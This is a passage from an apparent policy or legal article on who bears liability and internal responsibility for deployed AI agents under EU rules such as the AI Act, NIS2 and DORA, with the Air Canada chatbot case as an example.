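The product liability directive probably has the best arrangement for injured outsiders. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. This protects the person least able to investigate, and the companies can use their existing contracts to settle each one's share. Extending the rule to purely financial losses would be a much bigger step, because a single faulty model could cause small losses at thousands of companies on the same day.

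### The choice left to the company

None of these rules specifies whether the application team, the security function or the platform team should secure an agent. The AI Act expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for human oversight. NIS2 places its duties on the management body and does not assign them to individual departments. DORA requires financial firms to separate those who run technology from those who check it, but does not specify which team sets an agent's payment limit. NIS2 and DORA hold the board responsible first, which may reassure CISOs who fear personal liability, although the board can still dismiss them.

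A RACI table does not protect a company against a customer's claim. Air Canada could not have avoided liability by proving that its web team, rather than its fares department, was responsible for the chatbot. The table is more useful with a regulator, who may ask which manager approved the launch and what that manager knew at the time.

The evidence for an answer would be scattered across the retailer. The application team has the test results, the platform team has the logs, the security team has the report on its attack tests, and the head of customer service may have accepted the risk in a meeting with no minutes. Someone should collect these records before the launch, while the people who made the decisions still remember why.
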